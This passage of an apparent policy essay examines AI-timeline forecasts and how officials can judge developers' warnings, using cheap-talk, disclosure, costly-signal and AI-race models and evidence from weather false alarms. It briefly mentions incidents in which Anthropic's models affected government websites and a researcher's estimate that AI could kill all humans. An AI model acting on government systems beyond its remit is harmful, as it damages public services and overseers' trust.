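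If both forecasters answer twenty unrelated questions of the same kind, four of the events happen on average, which gives the careful forecaster a mean score of 0.16 and the lazy one 0.25. The lazy forecaster scores better only if eight or more of the events happen, which has about a 3% chance.

Forecasts about AI are never this independent, because one unexpected speed-up can make a whole year's worth of them wrong. Twenty forecasts about 2026 might be as informative as five or six independent ones. Even so, if a developer published ten dated forecasts with probabilities each quarter, officials would understand its judgement better within a year than they ever will from the 2025 letter.

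### The record on shorter forecasts

Anthropic has published nothing like that, but Amodei, its chief executive, has made at least one short-range forecast that can be checked. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Greenblatt judged that the first deadline had passed without AI reaching 90%, though he noted that the situation was somewhat complicated. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In September Kokotajlo told senators that AI was writing almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei's forecast therefore seems to have come true at the leading developers roughly a year late, but programmers elsewhere probably still write more of their own code.

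The verdict on Amodei's forecast depends on who grades it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as one of four misses among five settled predictions. But the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are unlikely to be typical. It also gives no credit for being nearly right, so Amodei's forecast gets the same mark as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

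Todd used a more lenient standard and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who heard them predict something in six months, and instead expected it in six to eighteen, would have been fairly accurate.

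Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict that it would happen sooner, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He was more optimistic than most, and expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

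The superforecasters failed despite their skill. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that their accuracy on geopolitical questions persisted over several years. Todd's explanation of his own mistakes may apply to them too. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one. Insiders had less need to guess because they could see the next models in training.

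Detailed scenarios have also done fairly well. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had revised this to about 75%. They could calculate this only because the scenario contained many dated, measurable claims, and officials can use the figure to judge how far to extend the rest of the timetable.

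The same calculation gives a very rough range for Anthropic. If what company leaders promise takes one to three times as long as they say, a date 21 to 24 months after March 2025 becomes a range from late 2026 to early 2031. However, Todd derived his rule from forecasts over much shorter periods, and it may not work for powerful AI.

Even so, not every dramatic forecast is likely to come true. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right.

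### From 2027 to 2050

Forecasters now disagree by more than two decades about the larger milestones.

The later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

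| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, autumn 2025 | Automated AI research | March 2028, as an internal goal |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | AI carries out the whole research process at AI companies | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Probably during 2027 |
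| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Superforecasters on the panel, spring 2026 | AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Median of 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Experts on the panel, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Two of these entries are easy to misread. Pachocki said that OpenAI used his date for planning and that it "may be quite wrong", so it is not quite a prediction. The panel's medians assume that AGI arrives this century. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Including the 20% chance that they would not moves the experts' median from 2050 to the late 2050s.

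Different definitions explain some of the gap. A developer that automated its own research but kept the system to itself would meet Kokotajlo's milestone but not the panel's, because nobody could buy the system. The system might also cost too much to run. Automating AI research is also easier than automating every office job in the economy, since developers have plenty of data on AI research and strong reasons to automate it first.

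But differences in definition cannot explain most of the gap between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. That is a higher bar than the panel's 90th-percentile professional, except that the panel's definition also has conditions about price and sale. They give this AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's experts gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 if it comes this century, or about 20% overall. Even allowing generously for the time needed to cut costs and launch a product, the two groups expect very different things.

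Forecasters disagree mainly about what follows when AI starts to do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect each improvement to speed up the next. GovAI's September paper considers such explosive progress possible but, as Olson reported, far from certain. It could be prevented by shortages of computing power, slow training runs, diminishing returns or parts of research that are hard to automate. A forecaster who expects one of these to hold AI back can agree with both Kokotajlo's forecast for 2028 and the panel's for 2050.

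Many of the survey's panellists might give earlier dates for AGI today. They predicted that AI would manage three- to four-hour tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026, but Mythos reached that range three days before the survey closed.

Forecasts at the other end have also moved a lot. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* shows one forecaster's median moving from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moving later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for the automation of software engineering at AI companies from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August the group's views had barely changed and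 the group felt somewhat more confident.

METR's report on Anthropic then led the group to move its dates much earlier. On 30 September, Kokotajlo gave senators his even odds by the end of 2028. By 10 November, he and his colleagues thought the automation of AI research would probably come in 2027. On 19 November, Croxton reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might also arrive in 2027, under a headline quoting "I was seriously wrong".

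It was better to revise the forecasts than to ignore METR's findings, but the date senators heard was outdated within six weeks.

### Inside knowledge and inside bias

Two estimates from August 2026 are strong evidence that developers know things about timing that outsiders do not. Even the most aggressive model in the AI Futures Project's update that month, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic, in a private report the same month, put its central estimate of the speed-up from AI just below two. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Still, Anthropic thought AI was probably already speeding up progress by an amount that some of the best-informed people outside the companies considered very unlikely even by November.

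Anthropic did not tell the public clearly how large its speed-up from AI might be. According to Brinsa, the published version of its report acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic said its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

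The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at 2, which gives the company a reason to find itself slightly below that number. This is an incentive to understate how fast AI is moving, whereas people usually worry that developers exaggerate it. Anthropic may still have reported its honest best guess.

There are also good reasons for the usual worry. People who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and there they mostly talk to others who expect the same. Investors also reward that expectation. But this selection does not fully explain Anthropic's date. Greenblatt, who talks to many people in the field, knew of nobody at Anthropic with timelines that short except Amodei and Clark, although he thought many of their colleagues had only somewhat longer ones. The forecast that reached the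 White House may therefore have been earlier than one from a staff poll.

AI developers can misjudge even how much AI is currently speeding up their own work. At one point Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude was speeding them up by 20% to 40%, while Claude was probably writing most of the code they committed. These estimates are hard to calibrate because an engineer has to imagine how long the same work would have taken without help. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

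An outside assessor with access to the same records can correct for some of this. METR had no product to sell and no threshold to stay below, and it still concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is about as far ahead as developers' own forecasts have been reasonably accurate.

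## When should officials believe a developer's warning?

Officials should believe a developer's warning to the extent that the developer would have kept quiet if the warning were false. A developer might give a false warning because it is mistaken or because it has something to gain. Amodei (2026) complained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's efforts to inform the public and argue for regulation bring accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. People who call him a doomer mostly think he is sincere but wrong, while those who allege hype or capture think he wants investors' money or rules that hold back competitors.

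Officials need separate evidence that a forecaster has good judgement and that they are sincere. Accurate past forecasts are good evidence of judgement, but they don't show that a company will resist slanting its next forecast when a stock market listing depends on it. An employee who resigns in protest has shown sincerity, but may still be wrong about the date by years.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. Altman's prediction of AGI before 2029, made in a phone call to Trump, was cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models how much such a message can convey. In the model, a sender has information that a listener needs to choose an action, and the listener knows that the two want somewhat different actions. The closer their interests are, the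 more precise the information that can pass between them.

Their best-known example can be adapted to this case. Suppose the urgency of preparing for transformative AI is a number from 0 to 100, every value is equally likely, and only the developer knows it. Officials want their effort to match the urgency. The developer always wants 10 points more effort than that, perhaps because the effort includes building power stations it would like to use. If officials took its figures at face value, it would add 10 to each of them. Officials would learn to subtract 10, so the developer would add 20, and officials could soon learn nothing from the exact figure.

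Officials can still believe two rough messages. The developer says "not urgent" when the true number is below 30 and "urgent" when it is above. Officials respond with efforts of 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer that sees 20 would like an effort of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie. At exactly 30 it would like 40, halfway between the two responses, so it doesn't care which message it sends. If the developer wanted an effort 25 or more points above the true number, officials could learn nothing from its messages.

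So an official can reasonably believe a developer with somewhat different interests when it says transformative AI is coming soon, yet ignore its forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027". A more exact forecast needs support beyond the developer's word.

An official who cannot check a developer's warning should consider how often the developer would give the same warning if it were false. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within three years. An eager developer would warn her 90% of the time if AI were going to arrive by then and 60% of the time if it were not. In 100 such situations, AI would arrive in 20, and the developer would warn her in 18 of those and in 48 of the other 80. Only 18 of the 66 warnings would be true, so a warning should raise her estimate from 20% to about 27%. A careful developer would also warn her 90% of the time if AI were going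 to arrive, but only 10% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise her estimate to about 69%.

| | Eager developer | Careful source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warns if transformative AI is coming | 90% | 90% |
| Warns if it is not | 60% | 10% |
| Official's estimate after a warning | 27% | 69% |
| Official's estimate after silence | 6% | 3% |

The two developers are equally likely to warn when there is real cause for alarm. They differ only in how often they give false warnings, and the calculation is the same whether greed or bad judgement causes these. As the last row shows, the eager developer's silence should change the official's view much more than its warning does, because a company that nearly always warns must have a reason when it doesn't.

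A second warning from another eager developer would raise the estimate to 36% if the two companies made their mistakes independently, which they rarely do. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of one another on 30 November. They read the same research, hire from the same pool and compete for the same investors. Three warnings from them are stronger evidence than one, but far less than three times as strong.

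In practice, the official doesn't know the 60% figure. She has to guess it from what the developer stands to gain, how it acts when it thinks nobody will compare its actions with its warning, and what it is willing to lose.

### Evidence that someone else could check

A claim is more credible when the listener can verify it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises the classic argument, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed for product quality. If buyers can check what a firm discloses, they will assume the worst about a firm that discloses nothing. The firm with the best product therefore discloses its quality. Buyers then know that the silent firms are not the best, so the second-best firm discloses too, and this continues until only the worst firm has any reason to keep quiet.

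Similar reasoning might work for measurements of AI research. If officials asked each developer every month what share of its research it had automated, and could check the answers, they could treat a refusal to answer as a sign that the share was high. But they couldn't infer this if the developer had an innocent reason for staying silent. Anthropic, for example, had a plausible commercial reason for redacting METR's evidence, so readers could not conclude that the redacted passages were the alarming ones. The reasoning doesn't apply to timelines, because nobody can verify a predicted date before it arrives.

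*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, examines warnings between competitors. Each of two laboratories has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Because they are racing, each may suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. If so, even evidence of an imminent risk won't lead them to act together.

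One of the model's two main results is a "hysteresis trap", named after systems that stay in an old state when conditions have changed. Both laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set the level of risk at which they would act too high, and compelling warnings fail to trigger a coordinated response. To use invented numbers, suppose a laboratory would lose 100 in a catastrophe, 10 by doing a safety project that prevents it, and another 40 in lost position if its rival raced on during the project. Each laboratory would gain from acting together once the risk passed 10%, but would wait until it passed 50% to act alone. At 30%, neither acts, though both would be better off if both did. Showing the rival the evidence may not help, because a laboratory that merely wanted its rival to stop would show it the same evidence.

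The other result is that selective disclosure, meant to make a warning look more severe, can undermine trust in shared evidence generally. Suppose a laboratory runs twenty tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of producing an alarming result by accident. There is a 64% chance that at least one will, so a laboratory that shows only its most frightening result will have something alarming to show about as often as the eager developer above, even when nothing is wrong. Its rival should therefore ask how many tests it ran.

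In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is already close to verifying the evidence for itself. Of the model's results, this one applies least well to governments. A rival laboratory has similar AI models and could rerun a test in an afternoon. Most officials have neither the AI models nor the staff to do this, so a developer has more room to choose what they see, and they have more reason to discount the warning.

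Governments have some advantages over a rival company in judging a developer's warning. They have no market position to lose to the developer, although fear of losing to another country could similarly set their threshold for believing the warning too high. They can pay independent testers, send inspectors, or require the developer to hand over every test result, not only the worst. They can also ask a competitor. If OpenAI tells the Commerce Department that its next model can run experiments unaided, engineers at Google could probably say whether that was believable, and would have little reason to flatter OpenAI.

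The model may also help explain why officials so quickly accepted the warning about Mythos, since the government already employed people who could tell a real software flaw from a harmless one.

But verification needs a checker whom officials trust, and they may not trust the one the developers suggest. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, who by September 2026 chaired the president's science and technology council, questioned METR's independence.

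### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Sacks has accused Anthropic of attempting it for more than a year. In October 2025, while still in the White House, he replied to a post by Jack Clark, calling Anthropic's approach "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

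Sacks repeated the charge on 30 November 2026, after Amodei suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. Sacks wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

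The objection is economically sound. An audit that costs $2 million would take a fifth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year, but 0.004% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. In July Axios made a similar point about certification, noting that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for it. The strength of the objection depends on which companies the rules cover. A law that applied only to the few companies training the largest models would cost a startup nothing. It would also not cover smaller models, and as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

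Critics also name other motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, his company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. The same forecast that frightens officials can attract investors and support requests for public help with permits and power. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes an interest the two leading companies share. Both keep their models' weights to themselves, have warned policymakers about powerful models whose weights anyone can download, and would benefit from more scrutiny of such models.

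These motives don't all encourage the same statements. An investor may like to hear that AI will transform the economy, but is unlikely to welcome hearing that the government should be able to block the company's next product. Amodei has said both. Altman's forecast to Trump, made while Altman was preparing to announce Stargate, fits the investment motive much better than Amodei's request for a waiting period does.

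Sacks has been less certain about the motive than his slogan suggests. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site that agrees with him, reported that in March he allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors. That is a very different accusation, because an ideologue believes the warning, and the question becomes whether the belief is right. By September Sacks was also disputing the belief, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

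According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied in August that both sides oversimplified. He said that Silicon Valley libertarians see capture in any regulation and people elsewhere see a check on corporate power, but that the effect depends on what the regulation contains. He added that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage. Officials can test that claim by reading the proposals, so it is a better answer than a declaration of good intentions, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts behind the proposals are correct.

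### What the lobbyists ask for

A company that used warnings to obtain burdensome rules would presumably lobby for those rules, but OpenAI has often lobbied against them. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said technology companies have long told the public one thing and paid lobbyists to promote the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

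This is decent evidence against the capture theory, at least for OpenAI, since auditors are the sort of fixed cost that Sacks thinks big laboratories want. But it doesn't make OpenAI's warnings more believable, because a company that seriously feared losing control of its product should welcome outside auditors. OpenAI might answer that it wants one federal rule instead of fifty state ones, which would be consistent with its 2025 letter.

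Officials could easily compare a developer's public warnings with what its lobbyists request. They would have plenty to examine, since Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI. The legislators those lobbyists visited know what they requested, which the count doesn't show.

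Anthropic has confused its listeners in a different way. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October the company proposed a bill under which federal law would override state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed such an override. A senior policy staffer at the company then retracted parts of the bill. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them. That position is coherent, but Washington's trust in the company still fell.

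### Warnings from employees

Some warnings come from people whose employers would probably have preferred them to say less. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because he believed neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on making AI behave as intended, publicly supported him but kept his job. Axios reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to find one.

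It is hard to read this as marketing. Employees usually own shares, so they too have some interest in excitement about AI, but telling future shareholders that the company is not on track to control its main product is a poor way to promote it. Kokotajlo gave stronger evidence of sincerity when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

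The employees' statement of July 2026 on pacing automated research is persuasive partly because some signers attached reservations to it. The Decoder collected some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the laboratories designed the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. A company running a campaign would probably have cut these comments. They make it more likely that the signers meant what they signed, which was a limited request for tools and did not include a date.

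None of this protects officials from sincere error, since people who share a fear of AI may all be wrong together.

### Paying to be believed

A costly signal is an action that would sacrifice too much for someone who didn't believe the warning. Resigning is one example, and for a company the obvious one is to stop developing the AI.

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer asks what Magma, his imaginary developer, should do if it falls about six months behind a reckless leader. Its best move may be to beg governments to intervene, but officials and the public might well see this as an attempt to slow the leader so that Magma can catch up. Magma's plea would be much more credible if it first paused its own development, because a company trying to catch up would not pause. Clymer calls this "self-destruction", since the developer gives up its chance of winning. He is tentative about this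 advice, and thinks a developer among the leaders should usually stay in the race, partly because it could stop later.

One reader of the playbook was uncomfortable with this conclusion. The reader gave perhaps a 15% chance that the other important players would listen if OpenAI, which the reader considered the leader, shut down and announced that its AI had done something extremely dangerous. The reader expected them to ignore a company outside the lead that did the same. On this view, shutting down would be least effective for the developers that most need a costly signal. Another reader thought a developer should spend everything it had left on safety research and lobbying rather than simply close, because that would do some good even if it impressed nobody.

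A leading company has the opposite problem from Magma's. When it asks everyone to slow down, it may seem to want to protect its lead, which is roughly what Karpf's description of Anthropic suggests. Mid-ranked companies could face both suspicions. An official who dismissed every warning from a company with a competitive motive would therefore have no developer left to listen to. The official would do better to ask what each developer has given up.

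Sacks has asked for this kind of proof. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". According to Constantin, he also told them to stop seeking an antitrust waiver or an approval regime, because product liability and market pressure already discipline them. He had a point that the companies should put their own money behind the warning. But antitrust law exists to prevent agreements between competitors to hold back a product, so the request for a waiver was not obviously a pretext.

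The companies usually answer that nobody can slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), a developer that did so would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the laboratories want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify everyone's slowdown at once. This answer is convenient for the companies, but it may also be right. Suppose a sincere developer would pause alone 20% of the time, because it usually expects the sacrifice to be futile, and a bluffing developer would do so 2% of the time. An official who starts out thinking the two equally likely should be 91% sure that a developer is sincere after it pauses, so a pause is strong evidence. If the developer doesn't pause, she should still be 45% sure that it is sincere, because most sincere developers wouldn't pause either.

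Anthropic has made a small sacrifice of this kind. VandeHei and Allen report that it recently pushed back its releases of frontier models and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. Six weeks matters to a company in a close race. But companies also delay training because they are short of chips or unhappy with their data, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies. A delay is convincing only if officials can observe it and a company that was not worried would not have chosen it.

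In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be safe to build. Officials have little reason to rely on that promise until he says what evidence would change his mind. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, in part to "signal seriousness to China". That is also an attempt to be believed, in this case by a foreign government.

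Better monitoring would make a pause easier to believe, though it might also make one less likely. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that would each like to stop if their rivals did. They always race on to disaster when trust is low, and are very likely to stop when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either can happen, and better transparency can at first do harm, because a firm that will soon be able to see whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to check before stopping itself. Stopping becomes self-sustaining only when detection is fast enough.

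A company that promptly reports its own failures gives up less than one that pauses, but it still loses something, which gives officials a reason to trust its other reports. Anthropic missed such a chance in the autumn. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told US officials on Thursday 8 October and published the news the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. That may be true, and a few days' checking is reasonable, but a company that asks officials to act on uncertain forecasts can't easily argue that they must wait for certainty about incidents.

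### What false alarms do

Developers can also lose credibility by being wrong, and the best evidence for this comes from weather forecasting. Around three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States where false alarms were more and less common, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other influences on casualties, it found that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical difference between areas), a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. Presumably people who had heard many false alarms were slower to take cover. The paper also found that longer notice and fewer false alarms saved about the same number of lives, so forecasters could not save more by trading one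 for the other. A developer deciding whether to warn early on thin evidence faces a similar trade-off between longer notice and fewer false alarms.

Other researchers have found a much smaller effect. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of the South Carolina coast, which two hurricanes threatened but missed in the summer of 1996. The first false alarm had little effect on whether people left for the second storm. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. The share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Residents did not know that share and overestimated how accurate the warnings were. Surprisingly, those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves.

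Simmons and Sutter's result deserves somewhat more weight than the surveys because they counted deaths, while surveys depend on what people say they do. Even so, they found that false alarms weakened the warning system they studied but did not destroy it.

A family that heeds a tornado warning spends half an hour in the cellar, and real tornadoes come often enough to remind people why they take shelter. Officials have never experienced transformative AI, so they have no such reminder. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a study by Yohei Sawada, Rin Kanai and Hitomu Kotani (2022), who simulated how a society's trust in flood warnings rises and falls. They found that this trust matters more where floods are rare than where they are frequent. By that reasoning, false alarms about AI could do more damage than false alarms about tornadoes.

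However, officials have staff who can ask why a forecast failed. Unlike a tornado warning that proves false, a failed AI forecast may still come true later. Amodei's prediction about computer code, for example, seems to have been early by about a year. Officials can easily miss the difference between a wrong forecast and an early one, as White House advisers did in August 2025 when they dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

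### Does a hedge survive a miss?

Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty helps advisers stay credible when they are sometimes wrong. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads overnight. A program advised them, and sometimes recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions when it included the probability of frost. Making the false alarms slightly rarer had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, reports a similar result for witnesses. A witness who had been confident about a mistaken detail lost more credibility than one who had been unsure of it.

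In eleven studies with 4,806 participants, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" but did not object to advisers who gave ranges or numerical probabilities (*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 2018). A developer worried that a hedged forecast will bore people should therefore do better with "one chance in five" than with "we're highly uncertain". None of the studies involved senior officials, forecasts several years ahead or advisers with shares to sell, so they are only a rough guide.

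Hedged forecasts also persist for a less flattering reason. Suppose an official thinks a developer is equally likely to be well informed or merely guessing. If it is well informed, the probabilities it states are correct. If it is guessing, the true chance of transformative AI by the end of 2027 is 20% whatever it says. The table shows the probability she should assign to the developer being well informed once the outcome is known.

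| Developer's forecast for the end of 2027 | If AI has not arrived | If AI has arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 11% | 82% |
| 40% | 43% | 67% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |

The firm forecast would ruin the developer's reputation if it proved wrong and make it if it proved right. The 20% forecast would have neither effect, because it told the official no more than a guess would have. A developer that wants attention before a share sale may be tempted to make the firm forecast, especially if it expects to have sold the shares by 2028.

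Forty per cent is twice the probability the official would otherwise have assumed, so it gives her a real reason to prepare. If the predicted event then didn't happen, she would trust the developer only a little less. She would lose much more trust if she had seen only a headline that left out the number.

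## Do warnings of imminent AI fuel a race?

A warning can also do harm because officials believe it. If US officials hear that transformative AI is two years away, they may decide that the United States has to develop it before China does, and Chinese officials may decide that China has to develop it first.

If a developer tells American officials that AI powerful enough to decide a war is close, they might reason that a Chinese company could also build it soon, perhaps before an American one does. Because coming second looks worse to them than an accident, they would fund faster development and drop rules that would slow it. Chinese officials would see the new data centres, read the speeches and draw the same conclusion about the Americans. American officials would then cite the Chinese response as proof that they were right to hurry.

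A warning can fuel a race only if officials believe that getting transformative AI first would be decisive. If AI spread slowly, as electricity did, a country that was a year late would lose some income but keep its independence. Officials also have to believe that their rival is close, because a country with a five-year lead has time to be careful. And they have to learn something from the warning that they would not have noticed anyway.

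For a warning to fuel a race, governments also have to be able to speed up, and often they can't. The US Air Force, for example, will spend over a decade just developing its new nuclear cruise missile, according to War on the Rocks. That slowness is less reassuring for AI, because private companies build it and officials can speed them up by leaving them alone.

### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

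*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal version of the worry. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

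A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The result depends on what the teams know about one another. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

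| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that abandons every precaution can make up the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams when μ is 1, but only half of it when μ is 2, so abandoning precautions then helps it less.

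In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know its own strength gains only a little by reducing safety, and it would run the extra risk even if it was going to win anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. When both capabilities are public, the leader has to consider the team just behind. Its safety level then equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1, because if it were any safer, the runner-up would reduce its own safety to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

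This result is weaker support for developers keeping quiet than it seems. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the case of complete ignorance was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know a good deal about their own models. Revealing it would move them from the third column of the table towards the fourth, which raises the chance of disaster in the first two rows but cuts it from 56% to 42% in the last.

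In the model, a warning could do more damage by adding a competitor or by making the existing ones more hostile. A government that responded by starting its own programme would add a third team. With μ at 2, an enmity of 1 and full knowledge, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance from 42% to 23%.

The model also leaves out a lot. Its teams know a capability either exactly or not at all, whereas a forecast of "2027" is vague and is more about when the race ends than who is ahead. The model has no way for teams to drop out or for governments to impose rules. Armstrong and colleagues mention that friendlier teams might agree to be safer than the model predicts, but don't model this. Most importantly for a developer deciding what to tell officials, every team in the model already understands that cutting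 corners can cause a disaster. Real officials may not understand this, and telling them could change what they want.

### Would a fuller warning favour restraint?

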